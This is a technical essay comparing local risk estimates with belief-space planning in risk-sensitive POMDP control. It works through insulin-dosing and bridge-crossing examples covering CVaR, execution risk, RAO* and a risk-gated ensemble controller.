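# Local Risk Estimates versus Belief-Space Planning in Risk-Sensitive Control under Partial Observability

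## Control with a hidden state, and how risk is measured

Risk-sensitive control under partial observability is the problem of choosing actions one after another when the true state of a system is hidden, the measurements are noisy, and some outcomes are so bad that a good average does not make up for them. Examples include robot navigation, aircraft collision avoidance, and automated insulin dosing. Karl Johan Åström set out the general mathematical framework in 1965. In principle, a controller can keep a probability distribution over the possible states and plan over how that distribution will change as observations arrive, but this usually takes too much computation. Many controllers therefore use a local risk estimate, which scores each candidate action by its danger now or within a few steps. How much worse they perform as a result depends on the problem and on the definition of risk,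 which is not fully settled.

Insulin dosing shows the difficulty. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, and an automated delivery system uses a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little insulin leaves glucose high for hours, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can quickly become dangerous, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood, as the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two more hidden quantities, the insulin already in the blood and the rate at which the gut is absorbing a meal. A new reading arrives every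 3 to 5 minutes, but a dose takes about 60 minutes to reach its peak effect. Unannounced meals are harder still to handle. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms designed for such meals and found typical detection times of 25 to 40 minutes.

A standard dose formula makes the effect of the hidden quantities concrete. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for diabetes software, uses this version:

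$$D = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{ICR}} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{\text{ISF}} - \text{IOB}$$

with a floor at zero and a cap on the maximum dose. Here $G$ is the glucose reading, ICR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, ISF is the fall in glucose that one unit produces, and IOB ("insulin on board") is the insulin still active from earlier doses. Take a reading of 180 mg/dL, a target of 110, an ISF of 35 and an ICR of 10. If the patient has not eaten and has no active insulin, the formula gives 2 units. If 2.5 units are still active, it gives none. If the patient has just eaten 50 grams of carbohydrate, it gives 7. The reading is the same in all three cases.

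Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, interviewed 24 participants after a trial of a dosing app, and 15 called the running count of active insulin, or insulin on board, critical to managing their diabetes. But this count is estimated from a model. *AIDCare* assumes exponential decay over three to four hours, and a given patient may absorb insulin faster or slower on a given day.

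### The POMDP and the belief

The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) defines a POMDP by its sets of states, actions and observations, a transition model, an observation model, a cost function, a discount factor $\gamma$ for later costs and a starting distribution $b_0$. The transition model $T(x' \mid x, a)$ gives the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ after action $a$, and the observation model $O(z \mid x)$ gives the probability of observing $z$ in state $x$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

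The controller never sees $x$. It can, however, maintain a belief: the probability distribution over hidden states, given all past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new belief is

$$b'(x') = \eta \, O(z \mid x') \sum_x T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)$$

where $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The sum predicts where the state has moved. The factor $O(z \mid x')$ then corrects the prediction by how well each state explains the observation.

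Suppose there are only two states, "absorbing a meal" and "no meal", and that the belief in a meal is 0.1. Over one step a meal in progress continues with probability 0.9, and a new one starts with probability 0.1. (In this example the dose does not affect whether there is a meal; in general the transition depends on the action.) The predicted probability of a meal is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

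Suppose the sensor now shows a rise, which has probability 0.8 during a meal and 0.1 otherwise. The two products are $0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$ and $0.82 \times 0.1 = 0.082$, so the new belief in a meal is $0.144 / 0.226$, or about 0.64. A second rise increases it to 0.93. If the first observation had been flat and only the second had shown a rise, the belief would be 0.56. The latest observation is the same in both histories, so a controller that used only that observation would have to treat them alike.

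A policy maps each belief to an action. A controller that minimises expected total cost needs only the belief, because it contains everything relevant in the history. Real controllers have to store the belief approximately, and Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains*, point out that the approximation adds its own randomness. With a particle belief, which is a finite set of weighted sample states, two runs of the same update on the same input give different results.

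### Four measures of risk

The simplest measure of risk is the probability of a violation, meaning entry into a state or region defined as unsafe. A chance constraint requires this probability to stay below a stated limit, and the period the limit covers matters a great deal. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in its theoretical analysis as the probability that glucose is below a lower bound at the next step, given the history and the proposed dose, and accepts a dose if that probability is at most a tolerance $\tau$. Execution risk is the probability of at least one violation from now to the end of the task. The paper's controller makes a decision every 3 minutes, or 480 a day. If each step carried a violation probability of 0.1 per cent, conditional on no violation so far, the chance of at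 least one violation in a day would be $1 - 0.999^{480}$, about 38 per cent.

A violation probability also ignores severity. Exponential utility takes it into account by replacing the expected cost $E[C]$ with

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \ln E\left[e^{\theta C}\right], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

Because the exponential grows fast, large costs dominate the average. For small $\theta$ the result is close to the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and as $\theta$ grows it approaches the worst possible cost. Choosing $\theta$ is awkward in practice because its effect depends on the units of cost.

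Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, has a parameter that is easier to explain. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Pariente and Indelman use the general formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\left[\max(C - w, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of $\alpha$ are more cautious.

For example, a large dose might bring glucose to target with probability 0.80 (cost 0), leave it slightly high with probability 0.15 (cost 10), and cause a severe low with probability 0.05 (cost 100). At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of outcomes contains all of the severe lows, with probability 0.05, and enough of the cost-10 outcomes to supply the other 0.05. The average cost in this tenth is $(0.05 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 10)/0.1 = 55$. The formula gives the same value, since the best $w$ is 10 and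 $10 + 10 \times 0.05 \times 90 = 55$. A popular shortcut, the mean of all costs above the 90th percentile, gives 100 here because it drops the cost-10 outcomes. The shortcut is valid for continuous distributions, but it fails when outcomes with the same cost fall on both sides of the cutoff.

A small dose, by comparison, is certain to leave glucose moderately high, at a cost of 20. Only the severe low counts as a violation.

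| Measure | Large dose | Small dose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 6.5 | 20 |
| Probability of violation | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.01 | 9.7 | 20 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 | 42.7 | 20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 55 | 20 |

The large dose has the lower expected cost, but the small one has the lower CVaR. Under exponential utility, the preferred dose depends on $\theta$. If the goal is to minimise expected cost under a chance constraint, a 10 per cent limit allows the large dose and a 1 per cent limit rules it out. Raising the cost of a severe low from 100 to 1,000 increases CVaR to 505 but leaves the violation probability unchanged. Calling one controller "safer" than another therefore means little without specifying the risk measure.

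CVaR needs one more distinction, because a task has many steps. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total cost of the whole trajectory. Iterated CVaR applies it again at every step, to the value of the next belief:

$$Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + \gamma \, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[V(b')\right]$$

where $c(b,a)$ is the expected immediate cost, $V(b')$ is the value of the next belief computed in the same way, and the tail runs over the beliefs that the next observation could produce. Pariente and Indelman choose this version because the recursive equations for static CVaR are hard to compute.

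Static and iterated CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose an accident of cost 100 requires two independent failures in a row, each with probability 0.1 and each visible to the controller when it happens. The accident has probability 0.01, so static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $0.01 \times 100 / 0.1 = 10$. Under iterated CVaR (with no discounting), the value after the first failure is 100, because the second failure makes up exactly the worst tenth of outcomes. The first failure likewise makes up the worst tenth of outcomes at its step, so the value at the start is also 100. Iterated CVaR therefore gives a one-in-a-hundred accident the same value as a certain one. Some designers will want that much caution, but they should be aware that iterated CVaR imposes it.

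### Why exact planning is hard

To plan exactly, a controller has to consider every action, every observation that could follow, and the resulting belief, then repeat this from each new belief. With five possible doses and ten distinguishable readings, each belief has up to 50 successors. Planning six five-minute steps ahead produces up to about 15.6 billion beliefs but covers only half an hour, before the first dose has reached its peak. Planning a full hour ahead produces up to $50^{12}$ beliefs, or roughly $2.4 \times 10^{20}$.

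Sampling reduces the base of this exponential but not the exponent. Pariente and Indelman analyse a planner that draws $N_b$ successor beliefs for each action instead of listing all observations. With $N_p$ particles per belief and $|A|$ actions, its running time over $T$ steps grows as $(N_p N_b |A|)^T$, and they consider it suitable only for short planning horizons.

In general, a cleverer algorithm almost certainly cannot avoid the explosion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Those problems include everything in NP. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the best history-dependent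 policy over a finite horizon either, according to a table of results in *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009). When the state is fully visible, however, the standard problems take only polynomial time, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that infinite-horizon planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that even a finite set of states has infinitely many distributions over it, and a planner may have to search infinitely many plans before it can tell whether a solution exists. Restricting the controller to a fixed amount of memory makes the problem decidable again, but the best policy within that limit may be worse than the best policy overall.

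The survey extends undecidability to discounted costs, and to near-optimal solutions as well as optimal ones. The claim about near-optimal solutions is too strong if "near-optimal" means within a chosen error. When each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, everything after step $T$ adds at most $\gamma^T c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a planner can stop at a finite $T$ and still meet the error bound. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, an error of 0.1 requires planning 104 steps ahead. Doing this by brute force is hopeless for the insulin example, but solutions with a proven error bound can be computed in principle, and in practice for small enough problems. An undiscounted probability of violation on a task with no fixed end has no such cut-off.

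These are all worst-case results. A small problem, such as deciding whether to cross a bridge that may not hold, can have so few reachable beliefs that a person can solve it by hand.

### Three senses of "local"

Controllers avoid these difficulties by leaving something out, and "local" can refer to any of three omissions. In the most familiar one, the controller evaluates danger over a risk horizon of a few steps and either estimates what happens afterwards more crudely or ignores it.

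Another approach is to replace the belief with a summary of recent history. The diabetes testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its controller 14 numbers, including the sensor reading, the insulin and carbohydrate on board, and the time since the last meal and the last dose. The true plasma glucose is not included. Such a summary takes little computation and is often sensible, but it doesn't represent uncertainty. For example, it gives the same value, 2, whether there are certainly two units of active insulin or an even chance of zero or four.

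Finally, a controller may apply the risk measure one step at a time, as with iterated CVaR or a per-step chance constraint, and never compute the risk of the whole trajectory.

A method may be local in one of these senses and global in another. Liu and colleagues use a 24-minute window of history instead of a belief, and their risk predictor has a short horizon, but their critics (learned functions that estimate the long-run value of an action) cover a much longer one. The window is short for insulin. A dose given 40 minutes ago is still approaching its peak but already lies outside the window, so its effect is missed unless a feature such as insulin on board carries it forward. Zhang and colleagues also plan over a limited number of steps, using a learned summary of the last 100 minutes, 6 hours and 24 hours, but they measure risk over whole simulated trajectories. They simulate each candidate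 sequence of doses under many disturbances and average the cost of the worst trajectories, for instance the worst 20 per cent. Pariente and Indelman plan over particle beliefs to the end of the horizon, but apply CVaR step by step.

These omissions need separate fixes. A longer look-ahead will not help Zhang and colleagues' planner account for a meal missing from its summary, and iterated CVaR would still treat that one-in-a-hundred accident as a certainty even with a perfect belief.

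## What exact risk-sensitive planning over beliefs computes

An exact planner works backwards from the end of every possible run, choosing the best action at each belief the controller could reach. Most real systems have far too many beliefs for this. The problem below requires a decision at only three beliefs, so a person can solve it by hand and check approximate methods against the answer.

### The bridge problem

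A vehicle has to get across a river. The bridge ahead is unsound with probability 0.1, and the vehicle cannot tell by looking. It has four actions:

- Ramp is free and safe for one step, but it commits the vehicle to crossing. The crossing fails if the bridge is unsound.
- Inspect costs 2 and fails with probability 0.02. Otherwise it reveals whether the bridge is sound.
- Detour costs 5 and fails with probability 0.04. Otherwise it reaches the goal.
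- Wait costs 0.5 and reveals nothing.

A failure costs 100 and ends the run. Otherwise the run ends when the vehicle reaches the goal. There is no discounting. Failures during inspection and on the detour are independent of the state of the bridge, and the vehicle observes any failure immediately.

Start with the situation after an inspection. If the bridge is sound, the ramp costs nothing. If it is unsound, the ramp costs 100, while the detour costs $5 + 0.04 \times 100 = 9$ on average, so the vehicle takes the detour. The expected cost of inspecting first is therefore

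$$2 + 0.02 \times 100 + 0.98\,(0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 9) = 4.88.$$

Driving onto the ramp immediately has an expected cost of 10, and taking the detour immediately has a cost of 9. Waiting leaves the belief at 0.1 and adds 0.5 to the cost of the action that follows, so a planner that accounts for the whole run never waits.

The execution risk of inspecting first is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 \times 0.04$, or about 0.024. Static CVaR needs the full distribution of total cost:

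| What happens after "inspect" | Total cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound and the vehicle crosses | 2 | 0.88200 |
| The bridge is unsound and the detour succeeds | 7 | 0.09408 |
| The inspection fails | 102 | 0.02000 |
| The bridge is unsound and the detour fails | 107 | 0.00392 |

The worst tenth contains both kinds of failure, with total probability 0.02392, and enough of the cost-7 outcomes to supply the remaining 0.07608. The average cost within it is

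$$\frac{0.00392 \times 107 + 0.02 \times 102 + 0.07608 \times 7}{0.1} = 29.9.$$

The same calculation gives 100 for the ramp and 45 for the detour.

| First action | Expected cost | Execution risk | Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10 | 0.100 | 100 | 55.1 |
| Inspect | 4.88 | 0.024 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| Detour | 9 | 0.040 | 45 | 43.6 |

Inspecting first is best in every column. However, a vehicle that waits forever never fails, so its execution risk is zero even though its cost is infinite. Execution risk therefore ranks plans sensibly only if they all reach the goal or the planner also accounts for cost.

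The answer also depends on the starting belief. If the bridge is unsound with probability $p$, the lowest expected cost is

$$V(p) = \min\{\,100p,\;\; 4 + 8.82p,\;\; 9\,\}$$

where the terms belong to the ramp, the inspection and the detour. The vehicle should take the ramp when $p$ is below 0.044, inspect when it is between 0.044 and 0.567, and take the detour above that. At high values of $p$ the inspection would probably bring bad news, and the vehicle would have paid for it and still have to take the detour.

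Extreme risk aversion makes the planner skip the inspection, even though this quadruples its chance of failing. Static CVaR prefers the uninspected ramp once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.025, and exponential utility does the same once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.38. At these settings, the objective depends almost entirely on failures, and a failure costs 100 on the uninspected bridge but 102 or 107 after an inspection. Raising the cost of a failure to 1,000 barely moves the CVaR threshold. A designer who wants failures to be rare has to use a larger $\alpha$ or constrain the execution risk directly.

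### What to store besides the belief

When the objective is expected cost, the belief is enough to choose the best option. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, attribute this to the linearity of expectation. Costs already incurred add the same constant to every option, so they do not affect which option is best.

Risk measures break this. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, survey the field using a general form called the optimized certainty equivalent, which for costs is

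$$\inf_w \left\{ w + E\left[\ell(C - w)\right] \right\}.$$

Setting $\ell(t) = \max(t, 0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $\ell(t) = (e^{\theta t} - 1)/\theta$ gives exponential utility. Both apply a nonlinear function to the total cost, so the effect of another unit of cost can depend on how much cost the run has already accumulated. The planner therefore has to keep some record of the past.

Exponential utility needs the smallest record. The exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^{\theta C}$ splits into a factor for past costs and a factor for future ones. Matthew James, John Baras and Robert Elliott used this in 1994 to replace the belief with a reweighted version of it, called an information state:

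$$\sigma'(x') = O(z \mid x') \sum_x T(x' \mid x, a)\, e^{\theta c(x,a)}\, \sigma(x)$$

where $c(x,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $x$. This is the ordinary belief update with one extra factor, which gives more weight to the states in which the past has been expensive. (It also leaves out the rescaling, which makes no difference to the choice of action.) The information state has one number per hidden state, so it is no bigger than the belief.

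In the bridge problem the extra factor cancels, because until the vehicle fails its losses are the same whether or not the bridge is sound. Now suppose that traffic forces the vehicle to wait for a step, and that an unsound bridge drops debris which does 20 of damage without the vehicle noticing. Let the belief that the bridge is unsound be 0.02, and let $\theta$ be 0.05. Without the debris, the vehicle should take the ramp, since under this criterion inspection only becomes worthwhile at about 0.024. With the debris, the weight on "unsound" rises to $0.02 \times e^{0.05 \times 20} = 0.054$, while the weight on "sound" stays at 0.98. After rescaling, the planner has to act as if the probability were 0.053, so it inspects. The vehicle has learned nothing and its belief is still 0.02, but if the bridge is unsound it has already lost 20, and the criterion penalises a further loss of 100 more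 heavily as a result.

Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, derive recursive equations for this criterion by a different route. They evaluate each history in an artificial model whose observations are pure noise, then correct the result for how likely the observations really were. In their equations, the value at the end of a run must include everything the controller has accumulated, whereas in an ordinary POMDP it would be zero. They warn that simply adapting the usual POMDP value functions does not work here.

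Laschos and colleagues extend the method to utilities that are sums of exponentials by keeping one information state for each term. With two hidden states and three exponentials, the extended method tracks six numbers plus the latest observation. It applies only to finite problems. The kinked function $\max(C - w, 0)$ in the CVaR formula is not a sum of exponentials, so static CVaR needs a different method.

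The general solution is to add the accumulated cost to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that this turns a problem with a visible state and any increasing utility function into an ordinary decision process. With discounting, the planner must also track the accumulated discount. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had applied the same idea to static CVaR in 2011. They fix $w$, find the policy that minimises the expected excess $E[\max(C - w, 0)]$ by tracking how much of $w$ is left, and then search over $w$.

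When the state is hidden, the accumulated cost may be hidden too. In insulin dosing, the harm from a past low depends on the true glucose, which the sensor only approximates. In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Bäuerle and Rieder therefore store the joint distribution of the hidden state and the hidden cost so far. Separate distributions of the two are not enough to determine the risk of the total cost. Suppose the state is A or B with equal probability, the cost so far is 0 or 50 with equal probability, and the rest of the run will cost 50 in state A and nothing in state B. If the past cost was 50 exactly when the state is A, the total is either 100 or 0, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100. If the past cost was 50 exactly when the state is B, the total is always 50, so its CVaR is 50, even though the separate distributions are the same in both cases.

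Storing the joint distribution takes a lot of memory. With two hidden states and a grid of 100 cost levels, it has 200 entries, and without a grid it is infinite-dimensional. Laschos and colleagues note that a common workaround is to assume that the controller can observe its running cost. This assumption holds in the bridge problem, so the planner needs only the belief and one extra number.

### Time consistency

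A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is optimal today is still optimal at every later belief when the planner applies the same criterion to the remaining cost. Expected cost has this property, but static CVaR does not.

For example, if we add a ferry that costs 40 and never fails to the bridge problem, the best plan at the start under static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is still to inspect the bridge, cross if it is sound and take the detour if it is not. This plan has a CVaR of 29.9, compared with 54 if the ferry replaces the detour and 40 for taking the ferry straight away.

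Suppose the vehicle has inspected the bridge and found it unsound. If the planner recomputes the CVaR of the remaining cost from scratch, it gets 45 for the detour and 40 for the ferry, so it switches to the ferry. The vehicle has then followed the policy "inspect, and take the ferry if the bridge is unsound", which had a CVaR of 54 at the start. This is worse than taking either the ferry or the detour immediately. A planner that anticipates this switch can reduce the CVaR to 40 by taking the ferry at the start, but that is still well above the 29.9 of the original plan.

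The two calculations conflict because they use different tails. At the start, the probability of finding the bridge unsound is 0.098, of which 0.08 falls within the worst tenth of all runs. The original plan therefore takes in about 82 per cent of what could happen after that finding. This is close to averaging over all of it, and the detour is far better on average. The fresh calculation, made after the finding, uses only the worst tenth of what could follow, which had a probability of about one in a hundred at the start.

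Tracking the accumulated cost removes the conflict, provided the planner also keeps the value of $w$ it chose at the start. The best $w$ for the original plan is 7. The inspection has added 2 to the accumulated cost, so only further cost above 5 counts as excess. The detour adds exactly 5 if it succeeds and exceeds that threshold by 100 if it fails, so its expected excess is $0.04 \times 100 = 4$. The ferry always exceeds the threshold by 35. The planner therefore chooses the detour, as in the original plan.

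With a larger remaining allowance of 40, the vehicle would take the ferry instead, because the ferry would have no excess and the detour would have an expected excess of $0.04 \times 65 = 2.6$. The choice switches at an allowance of about 37.3. The vehicle is certain that the bridge is unsound in both situations, yet the right action is different, so no policy that depends only on the belief can be optimal for static CVaR in general.

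Whether the controller should keep to the original plan depends on what the designer wants. Someone who runs the vehicle thousands of times and looks at the distribution of total costs should want it to keep to the plan. An operator facing an unsound bridge may reasonably prefer the ferry and may not care about the earlier odds. Iterated CVaR avoids this disagreement by measuring risk afresh at every step from the beginning, but it optimises a different quantity.

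### Execution risk and the RAO\* algorithm

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, worked out how to compute execution risk in a POMDP and gave a search algorithm, RAO\*, that finds the best deterministic finite-horizon plan that satisfies a chance constraint. For a given policy, the execution risk from belief $b$ is

$$\text{er}(b) = r(b) + \left(1 - r(b)\right) \sum_z P(z \mid b, a, \text{safe})\; \text{er}(b'_z).$$

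Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the present state is unsafe. The sum is over the next observations, each weighted by its probability given that the present state is safe. To get the next belief $b'_z$, the planner removes the unsafe states from $b$, rescales the rest, and then applies the usual update. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the derivation and extend it to continuous states and observations.

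Deleting the unsafe states prevents the planner from counting the same danger twice. Suppose the bridge has two spans, and both collapse if it is unsound. A vehicle that crosses without inspecting has a 0.1 chance of failing. The recursion gives this answer because it removes the unsound case after the first span, since a vehicle that has crossed that span must be on a sound bridge. If the planner kept using the original belief for the second span, it would get $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

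It also works when the vehicle cannot detect whether it has failed. Suppose a failed inspection still reveals the state of the bridge but causes damage that the vehicle does not detect. Each of the two resulting beliefs then assigns probability 0.02 to the vehicle having already failed. The execution risk is 0.02 if the bridge is sound and $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.04 = 0.0592$ if it is not. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.024, the same as before.

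To satisfy a limit $\Delta$ on the whole run, the planner has to know how much risk each branch may still take. Rearranging the recursion gives the limit for the belief that follows observation $i$:

$$\text{er}(b'_i) \le \frac{1}{p_i}\left[\frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{j \ne i} p_j\, \text{er}(b'_j)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of that observation given that the present state is safe. Take a limit of 0.03 on the bridge, and let the vehicle again notice its failures. The inspection uses up 0.02, and crossing a sound bridge uses nothing. This leaves 0.01 for the unsound branch, which has probability 0.098, so the execution risk within that branch may be as high as $0.01/0.098 = 0.102$. The detour, at 0.04, is well within it.

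If the inspection failed with probability 0.028 instead of 0.02, the limit for the unsound branch would drop to 0.021, and the detour would no longer be allowed, even though the detour itself had not changed. The best action at one belief depends on how much risk the plan takes elsewhere, so the planner cannot solve each belief separately. It has to track the remaining allowed risk as well as the belief, and decide how to divide that risk among the possible observations. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, explain that this is why algorithms for chance-constrained problems have needed strong heuristics or have been limited to relatively small problems, even when the state is observable. If the designer instead assigns a fixed penalty to failure, such as the 100 in the bridge problem, and minimises expected cost, the planner can again choose the best action from the belief alone.

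A simpler approach would apply the same limit afresh at every belief. With a limit of 0.03, the vehicle has no permitted route to the goal once the bridge is known to be unsound, because the detour has a risk of 0.04. This rules out every plan that reaches the goal, including the inspection plan, whose total risk is only 0.024. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe the choice of limit at each depth of the tree as an open question, and they begin their own comparison with the same limit everywhere.

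They also object to chance constraints in general, because these average over future observations. In their example, three observations are equally likely, and the probabilities of being safe afterwards are 0.1, 1 and 1 respectively. The average is 0.7, so the plan satisfies a requirement of 0.7, although one of the three observations leaves the vehicle in serious danger. They propose checking every future belief against the threshold and limiting the fraction that fail. This is a sensible requirement for an operator who has to defend each decision when it is made, but it does not replace a limit on execution risk, because small risks still add up over a long run.

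RAO\* searches for a plan by growing a tree of beliefs from the current belief. It uses optimistic estimates of future cost and risk at the edge of the tree. It then picks the best plan that appears to satisfy the limit, extends the tree along that plan, updates its estimates and repeats. To discard dangerous actions early, it replaces each unknown execution risk in the inequality above with $r(b'_i)$, which is never higher. This test rejects only actions that are too risky, but it can miss some. With a limit of 0.03, the ramp passes at first because a vehicle on the ramp is still safe. The test rejects the ramp once the tree includes the crossing. According to *Vulcan*, in the worst case the algorithm has to recompute its policy every time it adds new states, and can end up enumerating every possible policy.

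The optimistic estimates also make it unsafe to stop the search early. On the bridge, a search that stopped after one step would estimate the risk of the ramp at zero. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. After exploring part of the tree, RAO\* selects a plan with an estimated risk of 1/4, but the plan's real risk is at least 3/4. The paper's own planner instead keeps an upper bound on the risk, which starts at 1 and falls as simulations find enough acceptable paths.

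Chatterjee and colleagues also connect chance constraints to accumulated cost. They aim to maximise expected reward while keeping the probability of a low total reward below a limit. They add the time and the reward so far to the state, and define a violation as finishing with too little total reward. An algorithm for chance constraints can then solve the problem, but the state space is much larger.

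RAO\* is also limited to deterministic plans, although the best plan under a chance constraint may be randomised. Suppose the bridge problem has an execution-risk limit of 0.05 and the planner minimises running costs, leaving out the 100 for a failure. The best deterministic plan is to inspect first, at an average cost of 2.49. A vehicle that takes the ramp with probability 0.34 and inspects otherwise also meets the limit, at an average cost of only 1.64. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this gap can be arbitrarily large. But few operators would accept a vehicle that decides at random whether to inspect a bridge. The randomised plan is also time-inconsistent. If the draw selects the ramp, the risk of the remaining plan is 0.10, twice the limit, so a controller that rechecks the risk before moving will not proceed.

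## A learned near-term risk estimate for each action

An insulin pump that chooses a dose every three minutes cannot run a search like RAO\* over a realistic model of the body. The controller by Liu and colleagues, which uses the 24-minute window of history described earlier, does not maintain a belief. It learns from simulated experience how likely each candidate dose is to cause problems soon, and combines this with learned estimates of long-run value. They present it as an approximation to belief-space planning that takes less computation, and test it on glucose control and robot navigation.

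### How the controller picks an action

The controller first summarises the last eight steps in what Liu and colleagues call a proxy state. For glucose control, this contains the current sensor reading, its trend, the previous dose and a decaying count of insulin on board. A learned predictor then assigns each dose $a$ on a fixed grid a risk $\hat\rho(a)$ between 0 and 1, representing the probability of a violation within a short horizon. The predictor calculates this risk by forecasting how glucose will respond at the next step and putting the forecast into a fixed risk formula.

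Five critics estimate the long-run value of each dose. The controller takes the highest of the five estimates, $Q^+(a)$, and the lowest, $Q^-(a)$, and mixes them according to the predicted risk:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = \left(1 - \hat\rho(a)\right) Q^+(a) + \hat\rho(a)\, Q^-(a).$$

It discards every dose whose predicted risk is above 0.25 and gives the remaining dose with the highest mixed value. If no dose remains, it gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

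The predicted risk is also used to train the critics, which learn from the reward $r - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\hat\rho(a)$ instead of $r$. A critic estimates the sum of future rewards, so its values also reflect the risk predicted at later steps, though less directly than those of a critic trained on long-run risk. A dose that looks harmless for the next few minutes but causes a low an hour later can therefore get a poor value, provided the training data include enough such lows.

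The glucose controller has two more safeguards. A rule-based teacher chooses the doses during a warm-up phase of training, and hard safety shields suppress insulin whenever glucose is clearly low or falling.

### The gate acts only through disagreement

Rearranging the formula shows what the predicted risk does to the choice of dose:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = Q^+(a) - \hat\rho(a)\left[Q^+(a) - Q^-(a)\right].$$

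The deduction for risk is the predicted risk times the gap between the highest and lowest critics. If the critics agree, there is no deduction at all. Consider three doses that all pass the 0.25 threshold:

| Dose | Lowest critic | Highest critic | Predicted risk | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.20 | 8.8 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0.24 | 9.0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.20 | 8.0 |

The controller gives dose B, the riskiest of the three. This may be reasonable, since the critics all give B a high value and were trained on rewards that included a risk penalty. But that penalty is small. Liu and colleagues got strong results with $\lambda_{\text{risk}}$ between 0.05 and 0.20, and at 0.10 the difference in risk between B and A changes the immediate reward by only 0.004.

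The comparison between A and C is more worrying, because the gate ranks A higher even though the two have the same predicted risk, every critic values C at 8, and A might be worth only 4. The threshold removes every dose with a risk above 0.25, so the highest critic has a weight of at least 0.75 whenever the mixed value decides the choice. The gate is therefore optimistic in all of these choices, and it tends to favour the actions on which the critics disagree most.

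Liu and colleagues' own analysis also shows that, as the number of critics grows, the mixed value converges to the value the critics are trained to estimate plus $(1 - \hat\rho)\,\epsilon_{\max} + \hat\rho\,\epsilon_{\min}$, where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest possible overestimate and $\epsilon_{\min}$, a negative number, is the largest possible underestimate. They describe this shift as a conservative regulariser, but if the two errors have the same size $e$, the shift is $(1 - 2\hat\rho)\,e$, which is an increase of at least $e/2$ for every action that passes the threshold. Such optimism can be useful during training, because it encourages a learner to try actions it has little data on, but it is an odd property for a safety gate.

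In the bridge problem, the ramp is safe for one step, so a one-step predictor gives it a risk of zero and the gate uses only the highest critic. Suppose that each of five critics estimates the cost of the ramp by averaging 20 independent runs, and that all five have the correct cost of inspecting first, 4.88. A critic estimates the ramp's cost as 0 if its runs include no failures and as at least 5 otherwise. The vehicle therefore skips the inspection if at least one critic's runs include no failures, which has a probability of $1 - (1 - 0.9^{20})^5$, or about 48 per cent. If the controller averaged the five estimates instead, it would skip the inspection only if the 100 runs included four or fewer failures, which has a probability of about 2 per cent.

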